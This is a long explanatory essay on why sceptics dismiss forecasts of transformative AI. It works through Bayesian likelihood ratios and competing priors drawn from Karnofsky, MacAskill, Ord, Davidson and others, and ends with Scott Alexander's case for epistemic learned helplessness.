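# Why many readers dismiss forecasts of transformative AI whatever the arguments, and how forecasters should respond

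## The reader whom no argument moves

Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *AI Timelines* brought together several years of research by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then co-led, on when artificial intelligence might transform the world. Karnofsky admitted that no expert consensus supported his conclusions, and he expected that without one most people would stay sceptical "no matter what arguments are presented".

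Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different world. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he focused mainly on a system that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. He put the chance of seeing something like it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. A probability distribution like this, over the date by which a stated level of AI will exist, is called a timeline forecast. People easily misunderstand such forecasts. For example, someone who remembers only that Karnofsky predicted 2060 overlooks the roughly 50% chance he gave to it happening later or never.

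### The sceptic's five steps

Karnofsky wrote out the reaction he expected, and he wrote it with some sympathy. In paraphrase, the sceptic thinks as follows:

1. This is all too wild.
2. A claim to be living in the most important century of all looks like self-delusion.
3. Perhaps our time really is strange and unstable, which would make the claim less odd. But I don't trust myself to judge that, or the claims about AI, or anything else on so wild a subject.
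4. Very few people discuss this, they are much alike, and they talk mostly to each other. It feels like a story that clever people tell about their own place in history, with charts attached.
5. So call me back when there is a mature field, with hundreds or thousands of experts who criticise each other and have come to agree as climate scientists have.

He had felt most of this himself at times and objected only to the last step. One of his three reasons was that there may be no time to wait for such a field.

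After the list's opening complaint, the sceptic considers who makes the claim, who discusses it and whether he is able to judge it, but hardly mentions the content of the argument. Karnofsky's "no matter what arguments" is therefore literally true of this sceptic, but it is less damning than it sounds, because he has said that agreement among experts would change his mind. Many sensible people base their views on climate change on expert agreement too.

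In 2021 this reader had no expert to ask about transformative AI. The question drew on computer science, neuroscience, growth economics, the philosophy of probability and the history of technology, and no job or credential made anyone an expert on all of it. There was no expert consensus either. Outside specialists had reviewed several of the Open Philanthropy reports, and some disagreed sharply with parts of them, but in Karnofsky's judgement none showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus.

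Something closer to a field exists now than in 2021, but it has not produced the agreement the sceptic was waiting for. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly about AI. Disagreement between the experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The vast majority of the forecasts also fell far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was imminent.

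### What it means to be moved

A little arithmetic helps to separate a reader who ignores evidence from one who merely started a long way off.

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. The prior is the credence held before the evidence in question comes in. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The sum is easiest in odds, where a credence of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

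new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, and the evidence is a new measurement of how fast AI systems are improving. Anna's prior is 10%, and she thinks the measurement is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and her credence from 10% to 25%.

Ben reads the same measurement and also gives it a likelihood ratio of three, but his prior is 1%. His odds triple, as Anna's did, from 1:99 to 3:99. That leaves him just under 3%, so he may well look immovable to her. Four independent pieces of evidence of that strength would take him from 1% to 45% (81:99), but four essays about one measurement would count for little more than the measurement itself.

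Carol, like Anna, starts at 10%, but she gives every argument on the subject a likelihood ratio of one, so she stays at 10% whatever anybody tells her. Dismissing arguments this way can be reasonable. If Carol cannot tell a sound argument about AI from a clever unsound one, she is about as likely to come across a persuasive essay whether the claim is true or false, so a ratio near one is correct. Without a reason like this, she is not justified in giving every argument a ratio of one.

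### Three ways of saying no

Ben and Carol both end up unconvinced. A forecaster who treats them alike will answer at least one of them badly, so three reactions need separate names.

A reader may disagree with a premise. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of very rapid change, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil said his main disagreement was about a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research while the supply of computing power and data stays roughly fixed. The systems find ways to use those resources more efficiently, which makes better AI systems, which find more. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that, within about three years, this loop would run through many orders of magnitude of improvement before fizzling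 out. Erdil thought it 10–20% likely. Because Erdil had followed the argument to a specific step he doubted and estimated its probability, evidence about that step should move him.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), historians of the debate, call people like him "weak" sceptics. These sceptics are willing to forecast technology over the long run but dispute the rate of growth or the model behind the forecast. "Weak" here means that they reject little of the forecaster's method.

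A reader may instead give the whole argument little weight and say why. The "strong" sceptics in Fisher and Severini do this. The philosopher Margaret Boden, for instance, distrusted long-range thinking about technology in general, and the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to the next ten years. Such a reader does not need to find the faulty step in Kokotajlo's reasoning, because the objection would apply equally if that step were replaced. Other people can still examine the reason by looking up how long-range forecasts of technology have turned out.

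The third reaction is to reject the forecast without giving a testable reason, usually by calling it "too wild" and saying no more. Karnofsky suspected that people who react this way generally do have a reason. Similarly, when a founder announces that her company will be the next Google, listeners scoff because they know roughly how many start-ups there are and how few become that successful. That is a fair prior, and if a listener states it, the founder can explain what sets her company apart. A listener who won't state it, or who switches to a new complaint whenever somebody answers the old one, gives her nothing to reply to.

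Only the last two reactions are dismissal, which means rejecting a forecast regardless of the content of the arguments for it. The term is not meant as a criticism, since dismissing a forecast for a good stated reason can be wiser than agreeing with it.

Disagreement and dismissal can be hard to tell apart in a live conversation. In November 2026 Patel (2026) argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. A reader called Jim asked in the comments whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, because Jim did, and "this is not what I am seeing at all". The comment reads like a brush-off, but it also contains an observation that partly bears on the argument. Patel's case depended on how well AI can do AI research, and most people's daily work reveals little about that. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*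 (2026), Patel replied that he had himself argued for a year and a half that the models' weak ability to learn limits their usefulness at work. Jim didn't say what he would expect to see at work if Patel were right, so it is unclear whether he was disagreeing with the argument or dismissing it.

A reader can fully share the sceptic's first step, which is to find the claim wild, and still be persuaded, as Patel was. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His view changed over about three months, and he still calls the claim wild in the essay explaining his change of mind.

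### Date, impact and danger

Forecasters are as responsible as sceptics for another source of confusion. "AI will transform the world" combines a claim about when this will happen with a claim about how much will change, and many people also hear a claim about how bad the change will be.

A date means nothing until the forecaster says what is supposed to have happened by then. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reported a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and even odds that full automation of every human occupation would be possible by 2116. The two milestones sound nearly identical, but the dates are 69 years apart. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across the board, also depend on the definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează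 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) described a small poll in October 2026 in which 22% of 103 researchers thought that AGI already existed, when it was defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much more demanding standard, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date for that as 2050, on the condition that it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

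How much AI will change the world is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) granted that AI might reach some agreed level of AGI but doubted that the result would be very impressive or world-changing, even if earlier generations would have taken it for magic. A reader who shares this doubt could accept every date Kokotajlo offers and still expect a recognisable world. The institute's panel, by contrast, evidently thought that AI could change a great deal without first meeting the institute's definition of AGI. On average, its experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI, AI would matter at least as much as electricity did.

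Karnofsky's own forecast is a chain of such claims, and a reader who rejects the last one may still accept the first. He put the chance of transformative AI this century at two in three. If it arrived, he thought it at least 50% likely that humans as we know them would soon cease to be the main force in world events. If that happened, he thought it at least 50% likely that whatever replaced them could found a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Overall, he therefore gave at least a one in three chance to humans losing their central role, and at least a one in six chance to a successor able to found such a civilisation.

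Fisher and Severini point out that the question of whether AI will transform society at all comes logically before whether it will do good or harm, and that public debate tends to skip to the harm. Many people expect large changes and welcome them. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts expected AI to have a larger and more positive effect than the general public did. 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

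A question about catastrophe combines beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive with beliefs about how dangerous it will be. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably grave and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a figure. A low answer might come from someone who expects powerful AI in 2070, or from someone who expects it in 2028 and thinks it will be harmless. Much of the experimental research on what changes sceptics' minds concerns belief in danger, so it reveals very little about when participants who stay unmoved about extinction expect powerful AI to arrive.

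### How far apart the informed still are

People who follow the subject closely disagreed widely even about dates in late 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The blogger Zvi (*Quickly, There’s No Time*) thought that somewhat less likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The writer Ramez Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) argued from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI does far worse on real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. By contrast, Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) found that most forecasters had recently underestimated the pace of progress.

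Almost nobody could see all the evidence. Lifland and his co-authors relied most on a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR staff had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important data, and that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small speed-up. One sceptic complained that the METR report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

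## How much proof an unprecedented forecast needs

Karnofsky suggested looking for a prior behind the complaint that a forecast is too wild, like the one that makes listeners scoff when a founder claims to be building the next Google. Such a prior comes from a simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim seem very unlikely, however good the arguments for it. This view may be oversimplified, but it is still relevant.

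Another of his examples is the claim that college will be obsolete in ten years. College has been anything but obsolete for hundreds of years. Suppose we count three hundred of them, or thirty decades, none of which saw the end of college. A fair starting point for the next decade is then roughly one in thirty, which is odds of 1 to 29. Anyone who wants to bring listeners to even odds needs evidence that is 29 times as probable if college is about to become obsolete as if it isn't. That is her burden of proof. In general:

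required likelihood ratio = target odds ÷ prior odds

The comparison also means she has to show what will be different about the coming decade. Complaints about boring lectures won't help, because lectures were boring in all the decades that college survived.

Karnofsky gave up his own version of this reaction after trying several comparisons and finding that most of them left a burden of proof he thought he could meet. He accepted that some people would go through every comparison and still feel the claim was too wild.

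### An old rule about miracles

People demanded stronger evidence for stranger claims long before anyone forecast AI. David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that the harder a phenomenon is to accept, the more carefully we should examine it, though he also warned against denying things merely because we can't explain them. Carl Sagan made the idea famous in 1980 as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence".

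In terms of odds, Hume was asking whether the likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh the prior odds against the claim. If those odds are 999 to 1, the evidence must be more than 999 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false before a reader should think the claim more likely true than not. Sagan's slogan doesn't specify how confident the reader should become. To reach a credence of 10%, which is enough for many practical decisions, the reader needs a ratio of only 111.

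Extraordinary evidence can look ordinary. William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) gives the example of dealing out a shuffled pack of cards, face up. Any particular order has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who looks at the table should believe that the cards are in the order they see. A glance is enough because you would almost certainly see something different if the order were different.

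Now suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, suit by suit. This order is exactly as improbable as the other one, but you would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. MacAskill calls a claim like "I shuffled these cards and they came out in perfect order" fishy, because what you see has another explanation that isn't wildly improbable. So a tiny prior doesn't settle much until we also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

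### One century among many

MacAskill used the cards to argue against the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He defined influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing it. Karnofsky made a similar claim about this century, giving a 15–30% chance that it is the most important one in some sense. That range roughly matches the last two links in his chain of forecasts.

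The argument against such claims starts from a prior based on the number of centuries. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) supposed that the expected number of centuries ahead is a million. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is one in a million. Counting only the first tenth of civilisation's history raises the prior to 1 in 100,000, and raising it further to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. He put the ratio from a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance at around three, and noted that a ratio of 100 counts as "decisive".

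The later chapter counts people instead of centuries, so the forecast needs even stronger evidence. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. The arguments that AI will soon settle humanity's future were informal, and few outside critics had examined them closely. MacAskill saw no reason to give them much more weight than one well-run trial.

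He also found the claim suspicious because faulty reasoning could easily lead people to it. We see the importance of events around us far more readily than of those in the distant past or future. For example, Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, urged his ruler to crush the feudal lords at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

In the 2019 post, MacAskill roughly estimated how often such false alarms occur. If people in just one of the past hundred centuries had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the decisive time, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 100 per century, and such evidence can't have a likelihood ratio above 100. He thought this estimate generous to his opponents, because early Christians and people living through the Reformation or the world wars might all have had such evidence. A ratio of 100 raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000. After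 allowing for everything that makes our time unusual, he put the chance that it is the decisive one between 0.1% and 1%, though he called that range "very made-up and very unstable".

Karnofsky replied with a different prior. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the first humans, and it is much less surprising for an early century to be important than for one picked at random. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and begun exploring the solar system. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation to start within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of starting within the next 100. Either way, the chance that it starts this century is about 1 in 1,000.

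Even with a prior of 1 in 1,000, reaching a credence of 15% requires a likelihood ratio of (15/85) ÷ (1/999), or about 176. Reaching 30% requires (30/70) ÷ (1/999), or about 428. Five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of three each would be enough for 15%, and six would be enough for 30%, though it may be hard to find that many. Both required ratios are also above MacAskill's ceiling of 100. Combining Karnofsky's prior with that ceiling gives a credence of about 9%. So the two men's methods can be made fairly similar, and their conclusions differ mostly because of their priors.

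MacAskill also conceded much about the prior. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be brief, and we are living through it. He reasoned that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a phase, we should put at least a 10% chance on living in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives ours a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same as Karnofsky's figure. He added that fast growth gives us no reason to favour this century over the next few.

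Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, went further in a comment on the 2019 post. He agreed that no available evidence could clear MacAskill's bar, but he thought it was a mistake to treat all centuries as equally likely. Humanity can die out or have its values fixed for good only once, so earlier centuries deserve a larger share of the prior. Ord assumed that each century has the same unknown chance of such an event, provided it hasn't happened yet. Since our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, the chance for the next century is roughly 1 in 2,000. He then suggested measuring history in lives instead of years. About one in 20 people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure the chance rises to about 1 in 20.

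MacAskill replied that Ord's argument felt like a rabbit being pulled out of a hat. In the chapter he objected that Ord's prior depends heavily on the reference class, that it implies the most influential people very likely lived in the past, and that nobody would use it to work out who was the funniest person in history. He also pointed out that he and Ord were assigning priors to different things. Ord asked whether a decisive event will happen this century, while MacAskill asked whether we are among the most influential people of all time. Ord's question is closer to the one AI forecasters face, because a timeline forecast is about when an event will happen.

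The table shows how much depends on this choice.

| Prior for this century | Where it comes from | Ratio needed for 15% | Ratio needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Civilisation lasts billions of years and all centuries are equally likely | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill's 2019 post | 17,600 | 42,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky | 176 | 428 |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, measuring history in lives | 3.4 | 8.1 |

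Another objection is to MacAskill's assumption of a vast future. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, pointed out that people usually consider our time decisive because humanity may not survive it, so they are unsure how many people, N, are still to come. The right prior is then the average of 1/N over all possible values of N, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average N.

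If N is measured in millions and there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, this possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. In MacAskill's most extreme example, with a trillion trillion people to come, the prior was one in a million trillion, thirteen orders of magnitude lower. But almost all of the increase comes from the case in which humanity ends soon, so Mogensen's correction helps people who fear extinction and does very little for Karnofsky's claim about a galaxy-wide civilisation.

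This dispute concerns the end of Karnofsky's chain of reasoning. A reader could expect AI to automate scientific research by 2060 and still think that some later century will matter more. But as MacAskill pointed out, a reader can't consistently accept that a superintelligence built in our lifetimes will settle the whole future and reject the claim that we are among the most influential people ever.

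### What decades of failure imply

For the date itself, a more natural comparison is with how long people have been trying. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what this person should have expected in 2021.

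The simplest version of his model treats each year as one attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Let p be the chance you would have given to success in the very first year. It is as if you had already seen one success in 1/p tries. Each failed year adds another try without adding a success, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is

1 / (n + 1/p)

If p is 1/100, for example, a hundred years of failure bring the yearly chance down to 1 in 200.

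The chance of failing next year is one minus this, which is (n + 1/p − 1) / (n + 1/p). For the year after, it is (n + 1/p) / (n + 1/p + 1). When we multiply the chances of failure for m years in a row, each denominator cancels the next numerator, and only the first numerator and the last denominator are left. Subtracting the result from one gives

chance of success in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

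Davidson counted 64 failed years up to the end of 2020 and focused on the 16 years to the end of 2036. With p at 1/300, the chance is 16 / (64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%. The table gives results for two more values of p and two later dates.

| First-year chance p | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 38% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 20% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 10% | 18% |

The figures for 2036 match those in Davidson's report. The top row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule works poorly for technology. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

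Davidson therefore chose p by looking at other cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and technologies that transformed work and society. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100 and used 1/300 for his central estimate.

He also doubted that calendar years were the right unit. Researchers might get a new chance of success each time the total work done on AI grows by 1%, or each time the computing power behind the largest AI system does. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, which would give researchers many more chances by 2036. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by then was 8% when he counted researchers' work, 15% when he counted computing power, and 4% when he counted calendar years. He gave each method an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. The weighted average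 is 8%, and his full calculation, which also allowed for a later starting date and adjusted the weights for the failures so far, gave the same result. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, within a range from 5% to 35%.

These priors require much weaker evidence than the argument from centuries does. Moving from Davidson's 20% by 2100 to Karnofsky's two in three takes a likelihood ratio of eight. For 2060, moving from Davidson's central figure of about 13% to Karnofsky's 50% takes a ratio of about seven. Even a reader who starts from the low estimate of 5% by 2100 needs a ratio of only 38 to reach two in three.

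The model also offers a fair test of the common complaint that researchers have been trying for decades and have nothing to show for it. If p is 1/300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so most of the pessimism has to come from p. A reader who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% needs a p of about 1 in 1,500 under the calendar-year version. Since the model reaches even odds after roughly 1/p years, he would have had to expect in 1956 that AGI would take until about the year 3500. Some sceptics may accept that. Others will find that they have a different reason for their 1%, and they should give that reason instead.

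A good reason would be that the model leaves out almost everything people know about AI. Suppose we run the calendar-year version again at the end of 2026, assuming nobody has built AGI by Davidson's definition. With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 2.6%, and it would drop just as much if AI had made no progress in the previous six years. Epoch AI listed this omission among the model's weaknesses in 2022 and thought it made the near-term figures too high, because AI at the time was nowhere near AGI. A reader impressed by progress since then could argue that the same omission now makes the figures too low. Both arguments add evidence to the prior, as Davidson intended.

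### Two centuries of growth or ten thousand years

Another comparison is with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over two centuries, and Karnofsky thought that the AI he had in mind could push growth to 100% a year or more. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, doubles in under three. When he wrote in 2021, growth in the most developed countries was, if anything, stagnating, and a sceptic could fairly ask why it wasn't at least speeding up if AI was about to transform everything. Karnofsky thought this view was reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier.

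His answer was that two centuries are a small part of economic history. Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years. A common explanation is a feedback loop in which a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy larger still. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, a larger economy could build more of them, and the loop might restart.

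David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a report for Open Philanthropy, extended the long-run growth trend and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman warned readers not to take this projection too literally. His model can't fully account for a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution, so it fits even the past imperfectly. Economists also disagree about whether the historical data show steady acceleration or a series of separate eras, each faster than the last. Davidson's report on the question concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible this century.

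This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the same facts about the past ten thousand years can support opposite conclusions. If we apply the formula for repeated failure and count every year since civilisation began as a year without explosive growth, the probability of seeing such growth in the 80 years from 2021 to 2100 is 80/10,081, or less than 1%, even with the generous first-year chance of 1/2. If we count only the last two centuries, it is 80/281, or 28%. If we follow the trend instead of counting years, we get Roodman's projection, in which explosive growth arrives well before 2100.

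Some critics think the burden of proof stays high however one reads the past. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than humans depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, and speeding up one part of a process tends to create a bottleneck in another. Sustaining rapid growth despite these obstacles would be extraordinary, so he asks for correspondingly strong evidence. MacAskill, too, treats the growth of the last 250 years as an anomaly that could well fade, and cites signs that it is already slowing in the most advanced economies.

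Thorstad's objection applies directly to the feedback loop that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that only says when AI will reach some level of capability. AI could learn to do all the work of a research laboratory in 2040 and then run into the bottlenecks he describes. The timeline forecast would then be right even though the forecast of explosive growth was wrong. The growth prior is mostly about how much AI will change the economy, so a sceptic who cites it against a date should explain why he thinks AI that capable couldn't exist without explosive growth.

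### How much to discount for past hype

Many sceptics argue more simply that enthusiasts have promised human-level AI for as long as the field has existed and have been wrong every time, so today's forecasters are presumably wrong too.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read histories of AI to see whether this had happened. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions of that period were. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because many had learned from the earlier excess. A second wave of hype in the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks. Karnofsky concluded that expectations had probably been too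 high once, between 1956 and 1973, and that this didn't justify placing a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today.

Muehlhauser guessed that at the time he would have been persuaded by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantive early critic. But he wasn't confident of that, or that he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions himself. His doubt seems a better reason for humility than the number of failed predictions, because it suggests that an intelligent person can live through a bubble without noticing.

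A record of false alarms can justify ignoring enthusiasts who announce that transformative AI is near, but it doesn't make their announcements evidence against it. Suppose they announce it 90% of the time when it really is near and 30% of the time when it is far off. An announcement then has a likelihood ratio of three. If the record shows that they announce it 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is one, and a listener should keep the credence she had before they spoke. To go any lower, she would need to believe that enthusiasts are more likely to announce AI when it is far off than when it is near, and a string of false alarms doesn't show that.

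Readers can also easily count the same failure twice. The predictions of the 1960s failed because AGI didn't arrive, and the formula for repeated failure already includes every year in which it didn't. A reader who starts from Davidson's 8% and then halves it because "they always say this" has used AGI's absence both to reach the 8% and to halve it. The failed predictions do add information about how far to trust the people who make them. That is a good reason to give little weight to a founder's announcement, but a weaker reason to discount a forecast whose data and method anyone can check.

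### Which past cases count

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a prior. Every forecast belongs to many reference classes, and no rule of logic determines which is right. Transformative AI in this century could be classed as an event in one century out of a great many, the goal of a research field about 70 years old, a break in the growth trend, or the latest in a series of technologists' promises. It could also be classed with all the other times people have claimed that their own cause was hugely important, and as Karnofsky admits, most of those people must have been wrong.

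Since the reference class largely decides the result, people on both sides can pick one that gives the result they want. A sceptic can class any forecast he dislikes with prophecies of the end of the world, which have all failed so far, and dismiss it without examining it. A forecaster can do the same more subtly by putting AGI in Davidson's class of ambitious "but feasible" technologies, which assumes that it can be built. Counting from a later year also raises the estimate, because it leaves fewer failures to count. Davidson gets a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 with a low first-year chance and calendar years counted from 1956, but 28% with a high first-year chance, a start in 2000 and computing power as the unit. He thought the choice of first-year chance mattered most, admitted that it was highly subjective, and published a tool that lets readers enter their own numbers.

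One way to detect a conveniently chosen reference class is to apply the same reasoning to another case. Davidson asked whether his reasoning would give absurd results for other technologies. MacAskill tested Ord's prior in the same way, by asking what it would imply about the funniest person in history. Sceptics can ask whether their rule would also have led them to dismiss the Industrial Revolution while it was under way. If so, the rule may still be right most of the time, but they should know that it fails in cases like this.

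Karnofsky worried most about this blind spot. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusted any habit of thought that would reliably lead them to conclude that they didn't. This is a weak argument against low priors. Lottery players who assume they have lost are nearly always right, and the rare winner finds out by checking her ticket. His worry makes more sense when no such check is available. Someone who won't believe in transformative AI without overwhelming evidence is relying on that evidence to arrive while there is still time to act, and Karnofsky saw no reason to assume that it would.

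A forecaster who wants to be fair can report several priors and say how strong her evidence would have to be under each. For AGI by 2100, Davidson's low, central and high estimates are 5%, 20% and 35%, and raising them to two in three takes likelihood ratios of 38, 8 and about 4. If she thinks her evidence has a likelihood ratio of ten, a reader who starts at 5% should end up at about 34%, and one who starts at 20% at about 71%. Readers can find their own prior on the list and see whether they disagree with her about the prior or about the evidence.

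If she wants a single number, she can average the priors. Giving equal weight to MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 and Ord's 1 in 20 yields about 2.5%, nearly all of which comes from Ord. To keep the average below 0.1%, she would have to give Ord's prior a weight of less than 2%, which takes a lot of confidence in a matter that Ord himself compared to choosing axioms. But anyone can raise an average by inventing a generous prior and including it.

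The record offers some protection against a poorly chosen prior, because a prior that made the past look very surprising should lose weight. Davidson builds this into his full calculation, and the simple formula shows how it works. If we start in 1956 with equal weights on first-year chances of 1/2, 1/100 and 1/300, the chances of going 64 years without AGI are 1.5%, 61% and 82% respectively. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance and scaling the results to add up to one gives new weights of 1%, 42% and 57%. The weighted chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 6%. The record nearly rules out 1/2 but does much less to separate 1/100 from 1/300, since 64 years without AGI is unsurprising on both.

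## When it is reasonable to ignore an argument one cannot refute

A friend of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained that too few people have the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought you should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if you don't like it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible idea and explained why in an essay that he later reposted as *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. The essay amounts to a defence of readers like Carol, who gives every argument about AI a likelihood ratio of one.

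### Four explanations of Noah's Flood

When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory, and Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* was among the best of it. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they were so convincing that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted him. After several more rounds, he still didn't know who was right.

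Reading other cranks led him to stop trusting Velikovsky's arguments. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them had seemingly unanswerable evidence, but their theories contradicted each other. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. At most one of these four theories is right, so anyone who finds them all convincing has been persuaded by at least three false ones.

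Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history. Rather than spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, he chose to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone gives him a good argument that historians are completely wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will say that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness. He thinks most people are right to do the same with any belief that sounds weird, because otherwise politicians, swindlers and smooth-talking lovers could talk them into anything.

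Suppose a reader finds 90% of arguments for true claims convincing, and also 90% of arguments for false claims. If he then finds an argument for transformative AI by 2040 convincing, the likelihood ratio is 90/90, or one. If his credence was 5% before he read the argument, it should still be 5%.

Now suppose that only 60% of arguments for false claims convince him. The ratio rises to 1.5, his odds go from 1:19 to 1.5:19, and his credence rises to about 7%. Even if the argument feels decisive to him, that feeling is weak evidence, because most arguments for false claims still convince him.

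He would learn more from an argument that failed to convince him. That happens with 10% of the arguments for true claims and 40% of those for false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and his credence should drop from 5% to 1.3%. If a forecaster's best argument fails to convince someone this easy to convince, that failure counts against the forecast.

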